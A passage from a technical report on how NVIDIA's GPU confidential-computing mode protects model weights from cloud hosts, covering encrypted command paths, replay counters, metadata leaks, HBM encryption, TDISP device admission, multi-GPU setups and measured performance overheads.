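### One kernel launch

Once the tensor is in place, the guest can have the GPU multiply an input by it by launching a kernel, a program that runs on the GPU. CUDA must supply the kernel's code, arguments such as the addresses of the tensor and the input, and settings such as the number of parallel threads. Starting the work also requires an entry in a command queue.

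On an ordinary GPU, the arguments and settings pass through shared memory in plaintext, so the host could change an address and make the GPU multiply by the wrong tensor. NVIDIA says that in confidential mode the driver encrypts and signs all commands and kernels before they cross PCIe.

The driver cannot write commands into the protected region, but the GPU needs a command before it will fetch anything from outside. Gu and colleagues found NVIDIA's solution to this startup problem in its open-source driver for unified memory, a feature that moves data between CPU and GPU memory automatically. The driver first sends SEC2 a fixed set of signed commands through unprotected memory. They are not secret, and SEC2 checks the signature before running them. These commands set up 16 work channels inside the protected region, each containing a permanent command to fetch and decrypt the next batch of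 work.

From then on, the driver encrypts each batch and writes it to the staging buffer. The permanent command brings the batch into the protected region and decrypts it, and the GPU runs it. A companion channel then moves the work channel back to the permanent command so that it can handle the next batch. The GPU encrypts its completion signal before writing it to the staging buffer, where the driver reads it.

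CUDA launches probably work similarly, but Gu and colleagues label this as speculation. They suggest that a copy engine first moves the kernel's code into the protected region. The CUDA driver would then encrypt the arguments and settings, and a security engine such as SEC2 would fetch, check and decrypt them just before the launch. The researchers observed that the CUDA driver obtains keys for both SEC2 and the copy engines, which fits this account but does not prove it.

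The multiplication itself needs no further cryptography, because the code and the weights are already in plaintext inside the protected region.

### How counters defeat replay

As with Graviton's commands, the host could record a genuine message and send it again. Suppose the owner replaces a tensor to correct a fault in the model. If the GPU then accepted the old ciphertext with its genuine tag, it would restore the faulty version.

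The IV prevents the host from replaying an old message because it increases with every message. The driver and the GPU each keep their own count, and the receiver uses its own count, never a number supplied with the message. Suppose both counts are at 41 when the driver sends a tensor, and both then move to 42. If the host resends a recording of that message, the GPU checks it with 42, the tag does not match, and the GPU rejects it. The check also fails if the host drops or reorders messages.

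Changing the IV also hides repetition, since encrypting the same tensor twice produces different ciphertext. If two messages used the same key and IV, the cipher would flip the same bits in both, and an attacker who knew one message could recover the other. This matters for model weights because many fine-tuned models contain tensors close to public ones. Gu and colleagues found that all channels on one copy engine share keys for each type of user, but each channel keeps its own counter. The channels therefore have to use different IVs, presumably by reserving part of the IV to identify the channel.

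If all 96 bits of the IV counted messages, the count would last about 2.5 trillion years at a billion messages per second. But NVIDIA (2025) warns in its release notes that an application on several linked H100s will crash when its IVs run out, which suggests that only some of the bits count messages. AES-GCM also becomes less secure as a single key encrypts more data. NVIDIA (2024) promises secrecy for the mode's first general release only up to the limits of the AES-GCM standard.

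Nertney and Mandakolathur say the software replaces keys automatically. But according to the release notes from the same month, key replacement does not yet work on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, or on several linked H100s. On the linked H100s, the owner has to shut down the confidential VM and start it again to get new keys. The weights add little to the need for new keys because they cross PCIe only once, but a busy service sends prompts, commands and answers across it for months.

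### Erasing the weights

When software in the guest frees GPU memory, the driver sends signed commands to SEC2, which overwrites the memory with zeros. SEC2 checks each command's signature before running it, so the host cannot change a command to erase less. Clearing a large area takes several commands, and SEC2 reports back after each.

A more thorough erasure happens when the guest gives up the GPU. Once the VM and its driver have exited, the GPU stays locked until the host resets it. According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, the firmware then erases the GPU's memory, internal state and secrets, sets up the firewall, and only then turns PCIe back on. The BAR windows stay blocked until the erasure is finished, even if the GPU is restarting with confidential mode off. The host therefore cannot reset the GPU and read the old weights before they are erased.

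The GPU accepts only one driver session each time it starts. If the driver exits during a quiet period, it loses its keys and the service needs a GPU reset, which also erases the model. NVIDIA therefore requires users to keep the driver loaded even when it has no work.

### What the host can still see

Gu and colleagues identified six paths between the guest and the GPU and examined each for leaks and tampering.

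| Path | What is protected | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Management calls to the GSP | Contents of calls and replies | Queue positions, sequence numbers and message sizes |
| Memory transfers by the GSP | Contents | Timing that hints at the size |
| Memory error reports | Contents | A pointer that moves with each error |
| Unified memory | Most commands and completion signals | SEC2's queue and completion signals |
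| Memory erasure | Commands cannot be altered | The commands themselves and SEC2's completion signals |
| CUDA | Weights, prompts and kernels, according to NVIDIA | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The management calls exposed the most information. The driver encrypts their contents but leaves the queue's headers in plaintext in shared memory. The host can find the queue easily because a table of 129 addresses gives the location of every part of it, and the table's first entry is the address of the table itself. The host can search the guest's memory for a page that begins with the page's own address. In the 64 GB test VMs, this meant checking at most 16.8 million pages. Gu and colleagues confirmed that the table and headers were readable from the hypervisor.

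The host can use the headers to watch the driver's calls as they happen. When a call takes up more than one slot in the queue, its size often reveals its type. The host could also change the queue positions. Gu and colleagues say this might make the system skip, repeat or reorder calls, but they do not report a successful attack. If this channel uses counters like those of the copy engines, a repeated or reordered call should fail to decrypt, and the host would be more likely to crash the service than to make it carry out the altered sequence of calls.

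The timing leak was weaker. Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GSP over the lifetime of one VM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. An observer might be able to tell large transfers from small ones, but could not learn their contents. Bulk data such as weights goes through the copy engines instead.

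SEC2 cannot encrypt, so it sends its completion signals in plaintext, and the host can forge them. A forged signal might cause the driver to treat memory as erased when it has not been. That memory would normally stay with the same guest until the next reset, when the GPU's firmware erases everything regardless of these signals. The host can also redirect SEC2 to a different list of commands, but SEC2 should reject any without a valid signature.

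None of these leaks revealed any weights. In their conference slides, Gu and colleagues conclude that the mode protects bulk data but not always the information around it. They recommend encrypting the queue headers and making the timing less informative.

The largest gap in the study is the CUDA path, because it carries the weights. The evidence that the weights are encrypted on this path is NVIDIA's statements and the calls to the encryption library that Gu and colleagues saw. They do not report searching the staging buffer for plaintext during a weight transfer. Someone who controls both the host and the guest could do this by loading a tensor with known values and looking for those values in shared memory.

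Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, but they do not mention a reply in the paper. They tested driver versions 550 and 570, and later versions may behave differently. NVIDIA has already improved one of these paths. Older drivers signed erasure commands with a key that SEC2 also used for other work, while newer drivers have two keys reserved for erasure. One of those keys was still unused, and Gu and colleagues suggest NVIDIA may eventually use it to encrypt the commands.

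### Are the weights encrypted in HBM?

On Hopper GPUs, model weights are stored in memory as plaintext, and a firewall controls what can read the protected region. NVIDIA says that the H100's HBM is "considered secure against everyday physical attack tools and is not encrypted".

Published accounts conflict on whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt HBM. Chrapek and colleagues say that the B100, a Blackwell GPU, introduced HBM encryption, but they could not test it because no cloud provider offered the B100 in confidential mode at the time. Jain and colleagues say that HBM holds plaintext on both Hopper and Blackwell, and argue that encryption would slow every memory access too much. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential AI services, also says that HBM stays unencrypted, and lists encrypted links between GPUs as the addition in Blackwell. None of these sources reports a test of Blackwell's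 memory.

NVIDIA's documents from August 2025 support the second view but do not state it. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe Blackwell's improvements, including encrypted NVLink and a way to send data without the staging buffer, but do not mention HBM encryption. They do refer to keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but that sentence also covers Hopper, whose HBM is not encrypted, so it does not show whether Blackwell encrypts HBM.

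In the release notes, NVIDIA states that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition GPU encrypts its traffic with external memory chips. The otherwise very similar entry for the B200, a data-centre GPU with HBM, has no such statement. NVIDIA may therefore encrypt memory only where the chips sit outside the GPU's package and their wires are easier to probe. Chrapek and colleagues, or their source, may have applied this feature of one Blackwell product to the whole generation, which could explain their claim.

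The B200's HBM is therefore probably not encrypted, but only an explicit statement from NVIDIA or a physical test would confirm this. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that the next-generation Vera Rubin NVL72 system protects GPU memory, but this could mean encryption or only a firewall.

Until NVIDIA says otherwise, a model owner should assume that the weights are in plaintext in HBM on all these GPUs. The host's software cannot read them if the firewall works. To read them, someone with physical access would have to open the GPU's package and probe the connections inside. NVIDIA's threat model excludes this attack, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and very likely to destroy the chip.

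## How is the boundary extended to direct memory access, several GPUs and other accelerators?

The NVIDIA confidential mode described so far sends data through a staging buffer because the CPU does not let the GPU read private memory. Newer standards let a guest give a device it has checked access to private memory, so the GPU can fetch the weights directly. The largest models need several GPUs and sometimes several servers, so the protection has to cover those too.

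### How a guest admits a device

PCIe IDE encrypts the link, and the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) defines how a device joins a confidential VM. Intel's CPU-side implementation is TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO. Both need a security manager that the host cannot control. Intel uses its signed TDX module, and AMD uses the Secure Processor on the CPU die.

Admitting a GPU takes six steps.

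1. **Identification.** The security manager opens an SPDM session with the GPU, as NVIDIA's driver does in confidential mode, and the GPU proves its identity with a certificate.
2. **Link encryption.** The security manager sets up IDE keys in the GPU and the CPU's root port. Another device can then no longer impersonate the GPU on the link.
3. **Locking.** The host assigns the GPU to one guest, and the GPU locks its configuration. Synopsys' *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* explains that the lock must cover the registers for memory mapping, caching and DMA. The device must also report any tampering to the guest.
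4. **Inspection.** The guest requests the GPU's certificates, firmware measurements and a report on its interface, which lists the memory windows that the guest will use.
5. **Acceptance.** If the guest is satisfied, it asks the security manager to move the GPU from the locked state to the running state. Williams (2025) describes this request in the Linux code for TDISP.
6. **Memory access.** The CPU now permits the GPU's DMA to the guest's private memory. On Intel chips, Wu explains, the IOMMU translates the GPU's addresses with the same protected page tables that the CPU uses for the guest, so the hypervisor cannot redirect the requests.

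The GPU has to lock its configuration before the guest inspects it. Otherwise the host could present a correctly configured GPU, wait for the guest to accept it and then change the registers.

After these steps, the GPU can read the 34 MB example tensor directly from the VM's encrypted memory, so the CPU cores no longer have to encrypt the tensor or copy it into a staging buffer. The GPU sends a read request marked as trusted, and the CPU's memory controller decrypts the tensor with the VM's key. The root port then encrypts it again for the link, and the GPU decrypts it on arrival.

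However, admitting the GPU increases the risk to the guest. A GPU that uses a staging buffer can read only what the guest puts there, while an admitted GPU may be able to read much more of the guest's private memory. If the GPU's firmware had a serious flaw, an attacker might obtain disk keys as well as weights.

| Component | What it must supply |
|---|---|
| CPU | Security manager, IDE in the root port, and an IOMMU with page tables that the host cannot change |
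| PCIe switch, if there is one | Forwarding of IDE traffic without decrypting it |
| GPU | Identity key, IDE, a configuration it can lock, and a firewall around its own memory |
| Host software | Code to start the SPDM session, set up the link and assign the GPU |
| Guest software | Code to inspect and accept the GPU, and drivers that use private memory for DMA |

### Which combinations are available

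CPU makers have moved faster on hardware than on software. Intel (2023) published a TDX Connect specification in March 2023, and many Xeon 6 processors now support it. AnandP expected operating systems and devices to be ready later in 2025, and quoted Microsoft as saying Azure support was in early development.

Linux support took longer. *PCI/TSM* (Xu, 2026), a series of patches for TDX Connect posted in March, only sets up link encryption, which has to be in place before a guest can admit a device. Xu aimed to get the series into Linux 7.1 but called that target "quite aggressive". A request on the Linux Kernel Mailing List to add TDX changes to Linux 7.2 includes one patch from the series. That patch adds a virtual device that Linux uses to manage the TDX module.

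AMD is somewhat further ahead. The Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'* added link encryption for SEV-TIO, but only skeleton code for assigning a device to a guest. In early 2026, Kardashevskiy posted patches for the guest's side (*PCI/TSM: coco/sev-guest*). The user locks the device with one command, accepts it with another and loads the driver, after which DMA to encrypted memory should work immediately. These patches are the second of four planned phases, and device attestation belongs to the fourth. Without it, a guest that accepts a device has no evidence that the host supplied a genuine one.

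A cloud company can run these patches before mainstream Linux adopts them, and AMD publishes a version of the kernel that includes them. A particular cloud may therefore offer features that mainstream Linux lacks.

NVIDIA's documents from August 2025 are inconsistent about whether Blackwell GPUs support TDISP yet. In a white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur present it as an option on Blackwell with a compatible CPU, firmware and driver, but elsewhere in the same paper they place it "in the future". NVIDIA's release notes from that month list only modes that use a staging buffer. In a later benchmark on the B300, a newer Blackwell GPU, NVIDIA does not say how data reached the GPU. The guest ran Linux kernel 6.8, which is much older than the TDISP code, so the test probably used a staging buffer.

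The components needed for direct access therefore exist, but there is little public evidence that customers can rent a system that combines them. A model owner should expect a staging buffer unless the provider documents otherwise. The buffer mainly affects speed, since it contains only ciphertext in confidential mode.

### Models that need several GPUs

The Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights needs 140 GB at 16 bits per weight, more than an 80 GB H100 can hold. Serving software commonly splits each tensor between GPUs. With eight GPUs, each would hold 512 of the example tensor's 4,096 columns, or about 4 MB of its 34 MB. Each GPU multiplies its own part, and the GPUs exchange the results over NVLink many times for every token.

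NVIDIA's first solution for Hopper, called Protected PCIe, gives one confidential VM all eight GPUs in a server and the four NVSwitch chips that connect them. It encrypts data between the CPU and the GPUs, as the single-GPU mode does, but according to the release notes it does not encrypt traffic over NVLink and NVSwitch. NVIDIA says it removed NVLink encryption from this mode to improve performance.

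No other tenant shares those NVLink connections, because the VM has every GPU and switch on them. Attestation in this mode covers the switches as well as the GPUs, so the owner can check both. Someone with physical access can still tap the connections between the chips. NVIDIA's stated goals for confidential computing include stopping interposers on PCIe and DDR memory, but Protected PCIe does not extend that protection to NVLink.

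During inference, such a tap would mostly record intermediate results, which come from users' data, and not the weights themselves. These results could still help a thief. If an attacker recorded the inputs x and outputs y of a single linear step,

y = Wx,

then 4,096 independent inputs would provide enough equations to solve for all 16.8 million weights in the example tensor. In practice, non-linear steps between exchanges and rounding errors would make this much harder. Weights could also cross NVLink directly if the serving software copied them from one GPU to another.

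Protected PCIe has practical limits as well. It works only on air-cooled HGX servers, NVIDIA's standard eight-GPU design, and a customer has to take all eight GPUs even if the model needs only two. GPUs cannot exchange data directly over PCIe, and developers cannot use NVIDIA's profiling tools.

Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic. According to *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, they do this with dedicated circuits that run at close to the link's full speed. NVIDIA announced the feature before customers could use it. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described confidential VMs with up to eight Blackwell GPUs, while the release notes still listed a temporary limit of one GPU per VM.

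That limit no longer applies. A user in the forum thread reported working systems with eight B200s on version 590 of the driver, and NVIDIA now lists confidential computing across up to eight GPUs for the HGX B200 and HGX B300. Its B300 benchmark used a Qwen 3.5 model with 397 billion weights at 8 bits each. The weights take up about 397 GB, more than one B300 can hold, so the model must have run on several GPUs.

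NVIDIA calls the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* quotes a company representative as saying that the protection covers the CPUs, the GPUs and the NVLink connections, and VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every bus. These accounts rest on NVIDIA's statements, not on independent tests.

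A rack also contains many separate computers, so the owner has to verify that they all belong to the same protected system. An NVIDIA talk at the CC Summit (2026) described it as a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system.

| System | GPUs protected together | Traffic between GPUs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single-GPU mode | 1 | None | Release notes |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 | Plaintext | Release notes |
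| HGX B200 and B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted | NVIDIA's benchmark on the B300; a user's report on the B200 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted | NVIDIA's announcements |

### Beyond the rack

NVIDIA connects Vera Rubin racks with InfiniBand and Ethernet instead of NVLink. Jain and colleagues explain that networks between racks carry parts of the model as well as intermediate results. These networks often use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving its CPU.

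NVIDIA's GPUDirect RDMA lets the network card access GPU memory directly, but the August 2025 release notes list it as incompatible with confidential mode. The network card is outside the protected boundary, so the GPU would have to send plaintext to an untrusted device to answer the card's requests.

Data for a GPU in another server therefore has to take a longer route. The first GPU encrypts the data and writes it to the staging buffer. The guest decrypts it in private memory, encrypts it again for the network and passes the ciphertext to the network card. The guest on the other server decrypts the data and encrypts it for its own GPU, which decrypts it. One transfer involves three encryptions and three decryptions.

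TDISP could shorten this route, because a guest can admit a network card the same way it admits a GPU. AnandP lists smart network cards among the devices that TDX Connect supports. But IDE protects only the PCIe link, so the card or the guest would still have to encrypt the data before it left on the network cable.

Network encryption does not protect the weights if one of the servers is unprotected. Suppose the owner splits the 80 layers of the 70-billion-weight Llama model evenly between two servers, with 70 GB of weights on each. The second server has to decrypt its 40 layers to compute with them. If its GPUs are not in confidential mode, the host administrator can copy those layers through a BAR window. Jain and colleagues likewise note that a single server or accelerator outside the protected boundary compromises the protection of a mixed system.

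A thief who steals half a model cannot run it alone, but if the model was fine-tuned from a public one, the thief might fill in the missing layers from that original, as Zhang, Gong and colleagues did with image classifiers. The loss is greater when each server runs a complete copy of the model to handle more users, because one unprotected server exposes all the weights.

### Google, AMD, AWS and Apple

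Other companies have tried to protect models on their own accelerators, but they do not always aim to keep an outside owner's weights secret from the operator.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, processes requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. It runs on servers with Apple's own chips, in which the CPU and GPU share memory, so the weights do not have to cross PCIe to a separate GPU. Apple left out remote shells and similar tools that would let its staff inspect a running server. It also publishes the software for outside researchers to examine, and a user's device sends data only to servers that attest to running a published version. This protects users' data from Apple, but Apple both operates the servers and controls the models, so the system does not address the case of a model owner who rents a server from someone else.

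AWS relies on its Nitro System, which moves much of the work of managing virtual machines to separate cards and gives AWS staff no way to log in to the host. This design also covers servers with Trainium, the company's AI accelerator. NCC Group, a security firm, reviewed the design for AWS in 2023 and found no gaps that would undermine the company's claims. AWS can attest to the software in an isolated environment called a Nitro Enclave, but it signs the attestation report itself, and an enclave cannot access an accelerator. In 2024, AWS said it planned to encrypt data all the way to its Trainium2 chips.

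Google's Private AI Compute, announced in 2025, runs Gemini models on Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Google says the system keeps users' data private even from Google, and it hired NCC Group to review the system. Like Apple, Google owns the models it runs. A customer serving its own model on rented TPUs would need separate evidence that the same protection applies.

For AMD's Instinct GPUs, SEV-TIO supplies only the CPU's part of the protection. The GPU must also lock its configuration, block the host from its memory and prove its identity. Unless AMD states that a particular Instinct model does all of this, an owner should assume that the host can read its HBM.

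| Accelerator | Is its memory isolated from the operator? | Can outsiders verify this? |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode | Yes, from host software | Partly, through attestation; most of the firmware is closed |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple removed its staff's means of access | Partly, through published software and attestation |
| AWS Trainium with Nitro | AWS gives its staff no means of access | Partly, through an outside review and reports signed by AWS |
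| Google TPU in Private AI Compute | Yes, according to Google | Partly, through an outside review |
| AMD Instinct | Not established by SEV-TIO alone | Only if the GPU itself supports attestation |

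## How much performance does the extended boundary cost?

A GPU in confidential mode does arithmetic at almost its normal speed, because the weights are already in plaintext in its memory. *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* (Yang, Sonji and Jog) found that kernels that did not use unified memory took 0.48% longer to run, on average, on an H100. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured a large matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8% of normal speed. The overhead comes from crossing the boundary, because the CPU encrypts each transfer and places it in a staging buffer, and each kernel launch passes through a protected command path.

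### A formula for the added time

The added time is roughly

T_added ≈ D × c_D + N × c_N,

where D is the number of bytes that cross PCIe, c_D the extra time per byte, N the number of kernel launches and c_N the extra time per launch.

Asad and Grunseid measured both overheads on a B200. Confidential mode reduced the rate at which data reached the GPU from 51.6 GB per second to about 10. Transfer time therefore rose from 0.02 to 0.1 nanoseconds per byte, so c_D is about 0.08 nanoseconds per byte. A launch took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, so c_N is about 12 microseconds. They treat this value of c_N as a minimum because launches took about 31 microseconds when eight GPUs shared one confidential system.

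Yang and colleagues found that launches on their H100 took 1.42 times as long on average. They traced one launch and saw the guest repeatedly hand control to Intel's TDX module and the hypervisor, partly to obtain shared memory for a staging buffer.

### Loading the 16 GB model

For the 16 GB example model, the first term of the formula gives

16 billion bytes × 0.08 nanoseconds ≈ 1.3 seconds.

Loading would therefore take about 1.6 seconds instead of 0.3. Even a thousand launches would add only 12 milliseconds.

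The result depends heavily on the machine. *PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the rate on an H100 fell from 55.31 to 5.83 GB per second. The table applies each measured rate to the example model.

| GPU | Source | Confidential rate | Time for 16 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 NVL | Yang and colleagues | 3.03 GB per second | 5.3 seconds |
| H100 SXM | Tan and colleagues | 5.83 GB per second | 2.7 seconds |
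| H200 | Yin and Wang | 10.03 GB per second | 1.6 seconds |
| B200 | Asad and Grunseid | About 10 GB per second | 1.6 seconds |
| B300 | Yin and Wang | 11.26 GB per second | 1.4 seconds |

Much of the variation comes from the CPU, which encrypts the data in software. Yang and colleagues fixed their processor's clock at 2.1 GHz, and one core could encrypt only 3.36 GB per second. A core in Asad and Grunseid's newer server encrypted 13.9 GB per second, but their paper also reports a rate of 3.5 GB per second without explaining the difference. At that rate, the example model would take 4.6 seconds.

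A program normally uses one CUDA context, which is its session with the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that adding CPU threads did not speed up transfers within one context. Yin and Wang reached 34 GB per second on the B300 by running several processes, each with its own context.

Loading can take much longer in practice. Yin and Wang found that vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, an open model of about 63 GB, in confidential mode. They cut this to 8.4 seconds by reading the files in parallel and sending the weights through eight contexts. The 8.4 seconds excludes a total of nine seconds spent creating and closing those contexts, which could happen before and after loading.

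Yin and Wang describe the improvement as recovering a 34-fold slowdown, but they do not report how long either loader takes with confidential mode off. At 11.26 GB per second, transferring 63 GB takes less than six seconds, so encrypting the data cannot account for most of the 287 seconds. Just giving the standard loader eight threads reduced the time to 57 seconds.

### Generating one token

The weights do not cross PCIe during generation. The guest sends the GPU a few small inputs and reads back the chosen tokens, which take up about 512 bytes for 128 users. The formula's first term is therefore far below a microsecond, and the launches account for most of the total.

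Asad and Grunseid counted about 185 launches per step when vLLM ran a Qwen 3.5 model with 9 billion weights. The 16 GB example has 8 billion weights, so its count should be similar:

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds.

In their test, with eight simultaneous requests, a step took 6.79 milliseconds instead of 4.51, an increase of 2.28. The formula was less accurate for a synthetic program that imitates a language model. It predicted an increase of about 2.2 milliseconds for that program's 181 launches, but the measured increase was 3.7 milliseconds.

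The formula also leaves out the time the GPU spends waiting for data. If a GPU normally computes during a transfer, but confidential mode makes it stop until the transfer finishes, the delay can be much longer than the extra encryption time.

### Which workloads expose the cost

A large batch spreads the launch delay over more users, because each step incurs the same 2.2 milliseconds whether it produces one token or 64. That delay lengthens a 4.5-millisecond step by about half, but a 22-millisecond step by only 10%. Larger batches also make each kernel run longer, which gives the CPU time to prepare the next launch. Yang and colleagues found that this overlap hid most of the launch delay in programs with long kernels, but not in those with many short ones.

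Each model swap repeats the delay of moving the weights. If a service alternates between two 16 GB models on one GPU and each swap takes 1.3 extra seconds, it loses about 2% of its time when it swaps once a minute and 13% when it swaps every ten seconds.

Throughput loss is greatest when a model does not fit on the GPU. Tan and colleagues ran OPT-66B, which needs 132 GB, on an 80 GB H100. At least 52 GB of weights had to stay in main memory and cross PCIe on every pass through the model. The transfer takes 0.9 seconds at the normal rate and 8.9 seconds in confidential mode. If transfers took up all the time, throughput would fall by 89%, and the measured loss was up to 88.2%.

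Offloading the key-value cache to main memory to free space on the GPU causes the same problem on a smaller scale. Tan and colleagues served OPT-30B with vLLM and found little difference in speed when requests were few. As traffic increased, vLLM began to offload parts of the cache, and performance fell by 33.3% to 52.8%.

Unified memory, which transfers data automatically, can be slower still. Yang and colleagues found that kernels using it in confidential mode took 189 times as long, on average, as the same kernels without unified memory or confidential mode, because the GPU has to wait for encrypted transfers when pages are missing.

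When a model runs on several GPUs, short answers lose more throughput for another reason. Blackwell GPUs encrypt the data they exchange over NVLink, so the formula needs a third term for those bytes. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced NVLink bandwidth by 11% to 18%, depending on which part of the GPU moved the data. The GPUs exchange most of this data while they process the prompt, so the slowdown takes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short. With a prompt of 1,024 tokens on eight B200s, throughput fell by 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens but only 1.1% for answers of 2,048.

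### What the benchmarks found

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports tests on a rented Google Cloud machine with one H100. The throughput gap was 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, measured as a percentage of confidential throughput. Measured as a percentage of normal throughput, the losses were 15.0% and 17.5%.

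NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal inference performance, based on a test of Qwen3.5-397B on B300 GPUs. In its table, only two of the 14 combinations of load and prompt length reached 98%. Losses ranged from 1.0% to 7.5% and averaged 3.9%.

The table gives every result as a loss from normal throughput. The figures for Yang and colleagues come from the rounded speeds they published.

| Source | GPU | Model and software | Load | Throughput lost |
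|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | H100 | Llama 3, 8 billion weights, vLLM | Batches of 1 to 4 | 9% to 12% |
| Yang and colleagues | H100 | Same | Batch of 128, sequences of 512 or 1,024 tokens | About 0% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | 16 to 64 simultaneous requests | 34% to 39% |
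| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, modified SGLang | 1 to 32 simultaneous requests | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, modified SGLang | 32 simultaneous requests, long answers | About 3% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, standard vLLM | Up to 128 simultaneous requests | 13% to 26% |
| NVIDIA | B300s | Qwen3.5-397B, modified SGLang | 4 to 256 simultaneous requests | 1.0% to 7.5% |

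The losses depend more on software and load than on the GPU's generation. The standard version of SGLang, an open-source model server like vLLM, lost over a third of its throughput on a B200, while modified versions lost a few percent or less on the same generation of hardware. NVIDIA's figures therefore seem plausible for a tuned system, but a customer who installs standard software should not expect them.

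A faster GPU can make the relative loss larger because it shortens the arithmetic but not the transfers. Yin and Wang found that the same model lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300, though the vLLM versions differed.

Wang and colleagues' H100 results are harder to explain because they did not measure transfers or launches separately. Their fixed-rate test appears to have overloaded the server. Mistral-7B took an average of 280 seconds to produce a first token in normal mode and 341 seconds in confidential mode, so requests probably spent most of that time in a queue. The throughput figures from a separate test are more useful. Qwen3-30B-A3B reached its maximum throughput at 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and 40 in normal mode. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity as a starting point.

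Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode reserved 700 MB of memory on a B200, less than 0.5% of the total. It never increased power use in their tests, and slower runs used less power because the GPU was idle more often. Keeping the model on the CPU, as Chrapek and colleagues did, avoids transfers between the CPU and GPU but gives up the GPU's speed.

### CUDA graphs: fewer launches

A CUDA graph records a sequence of kernels and lets the CPU start them all with one command. In Asad and Grunseid's synthetic test, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long when the CPU launched every kernel separately, but only 1.04 times as long when the whole step was in one graph.

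Serving programs do not usually achieve this, because they split the graph. vLLM splits it at every attention layer, where the model relates each token to earlier ones, so 185 launches remained in the earlier example. Graphs still raised the confidential system's throughput from 127 to 1,179 tokens per second and cut its loss relative to normal mode from 48% to 33%.

Developers can also combine several kernels into one. Yang and colleagues found that this reduced launch time up to a point, but the first launch of any new kernel was slow, and merging everything into a single kernel was not fastest.

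### Asynchronous copies: less waiting

Serving programs normally start the next step while the CPU is still reading the previous step's tokens from the GPU. To do this, they request an asynchronous copy, which should let the CPU continue immediately. In confidential mode, the request blocks the CPU thread until the copy is complete, so the GPU runs out of work. In the test of Qwen3-8B, which is nearly the same size as the 16 GB example, this raised the time per token from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds with 64 simultaneous requests.

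The fix is to let a separate CPU thread wait for the copy while the main thread prepares the next step. On one GPU, Asad and Grunseid's modified SGLang reduced the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as in normal mode. NVIDIA used a similar change in its B300 benchmark. With the fix, Qwen2.5-72B had a median loss of 1.2% and a maximum of 6.5% across ten combinations of prompt and answer length.

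Yin and Wang tried the simpler change of turning off vLLM's overlap altogether on the B300. Throughput for Qwen3.6-27B rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 in normal mode, which recovered 57% of the loss. They also tried a separate thread, which raised throughput with 512 simultaneous requests from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, or 92% of the normal 6,020. They say this recovered up to 92% of the loss, but their figures show that it recovered about half. They ran this test only once, although a similar change on an H200 raised throughput by 6% to 7%.

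Asad and Grunseid identify launches as the main cause of the slowdown, while Yin and Wang identify small copies to the GPU. In Yin and Wang's profile, 1,138 such copies accounted for nearly all of the lost time, and each took 1.39 milliseconds instead of 0.03. But reusing the memory for these copies did not help, and combining some of them helped only slightly. The copies probably spent most of that time waiting for other transfers, which would explain why a change in scheduling worked better.

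The loads also differed. Asad and Grunseid's calculation used eight requests, where launches take up a large part of each short step. Yin and Wang used 128 requests, and each step took 8.7 milliseconds longer. 185 launches at 12 microseconds each would account for only a quarter of that increase, so each explanation may be right for its own test.

Offloading less data also reduces the delay. In one of Yin and Wang's tests on an RTX Pro 6000, vLLM offloaded 2.3 GB of cache by default. When they saved only blocks that requests had used at least twice, this fell to 2.3 MB, and the first token arrived after 544 milliseconds instead of 1,615.

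### PipeLLM: encrypting before the GPU asks

If a model is too large for the GPU's memory, the weights still have to cross PCIe. Normally the CPU encrypts a layer only when the GPU needs it, and the GPU waits. PipeLLM hides the encryption time by having the CPU encrypt the next layer before the GPU requests it, while the GPU is still computing with the current one.

PipeLLM has to predict both what data the GPU will request and which counter value the message will use. The requests are fairly predictable because offloaded layers return in the same order on every pass, and vLLM restores the most recently offloaded cache first. PipeLLM recognises these transfers by their size, since they usually exceed 128 kilobytes and most others are under 8 kilobytes.

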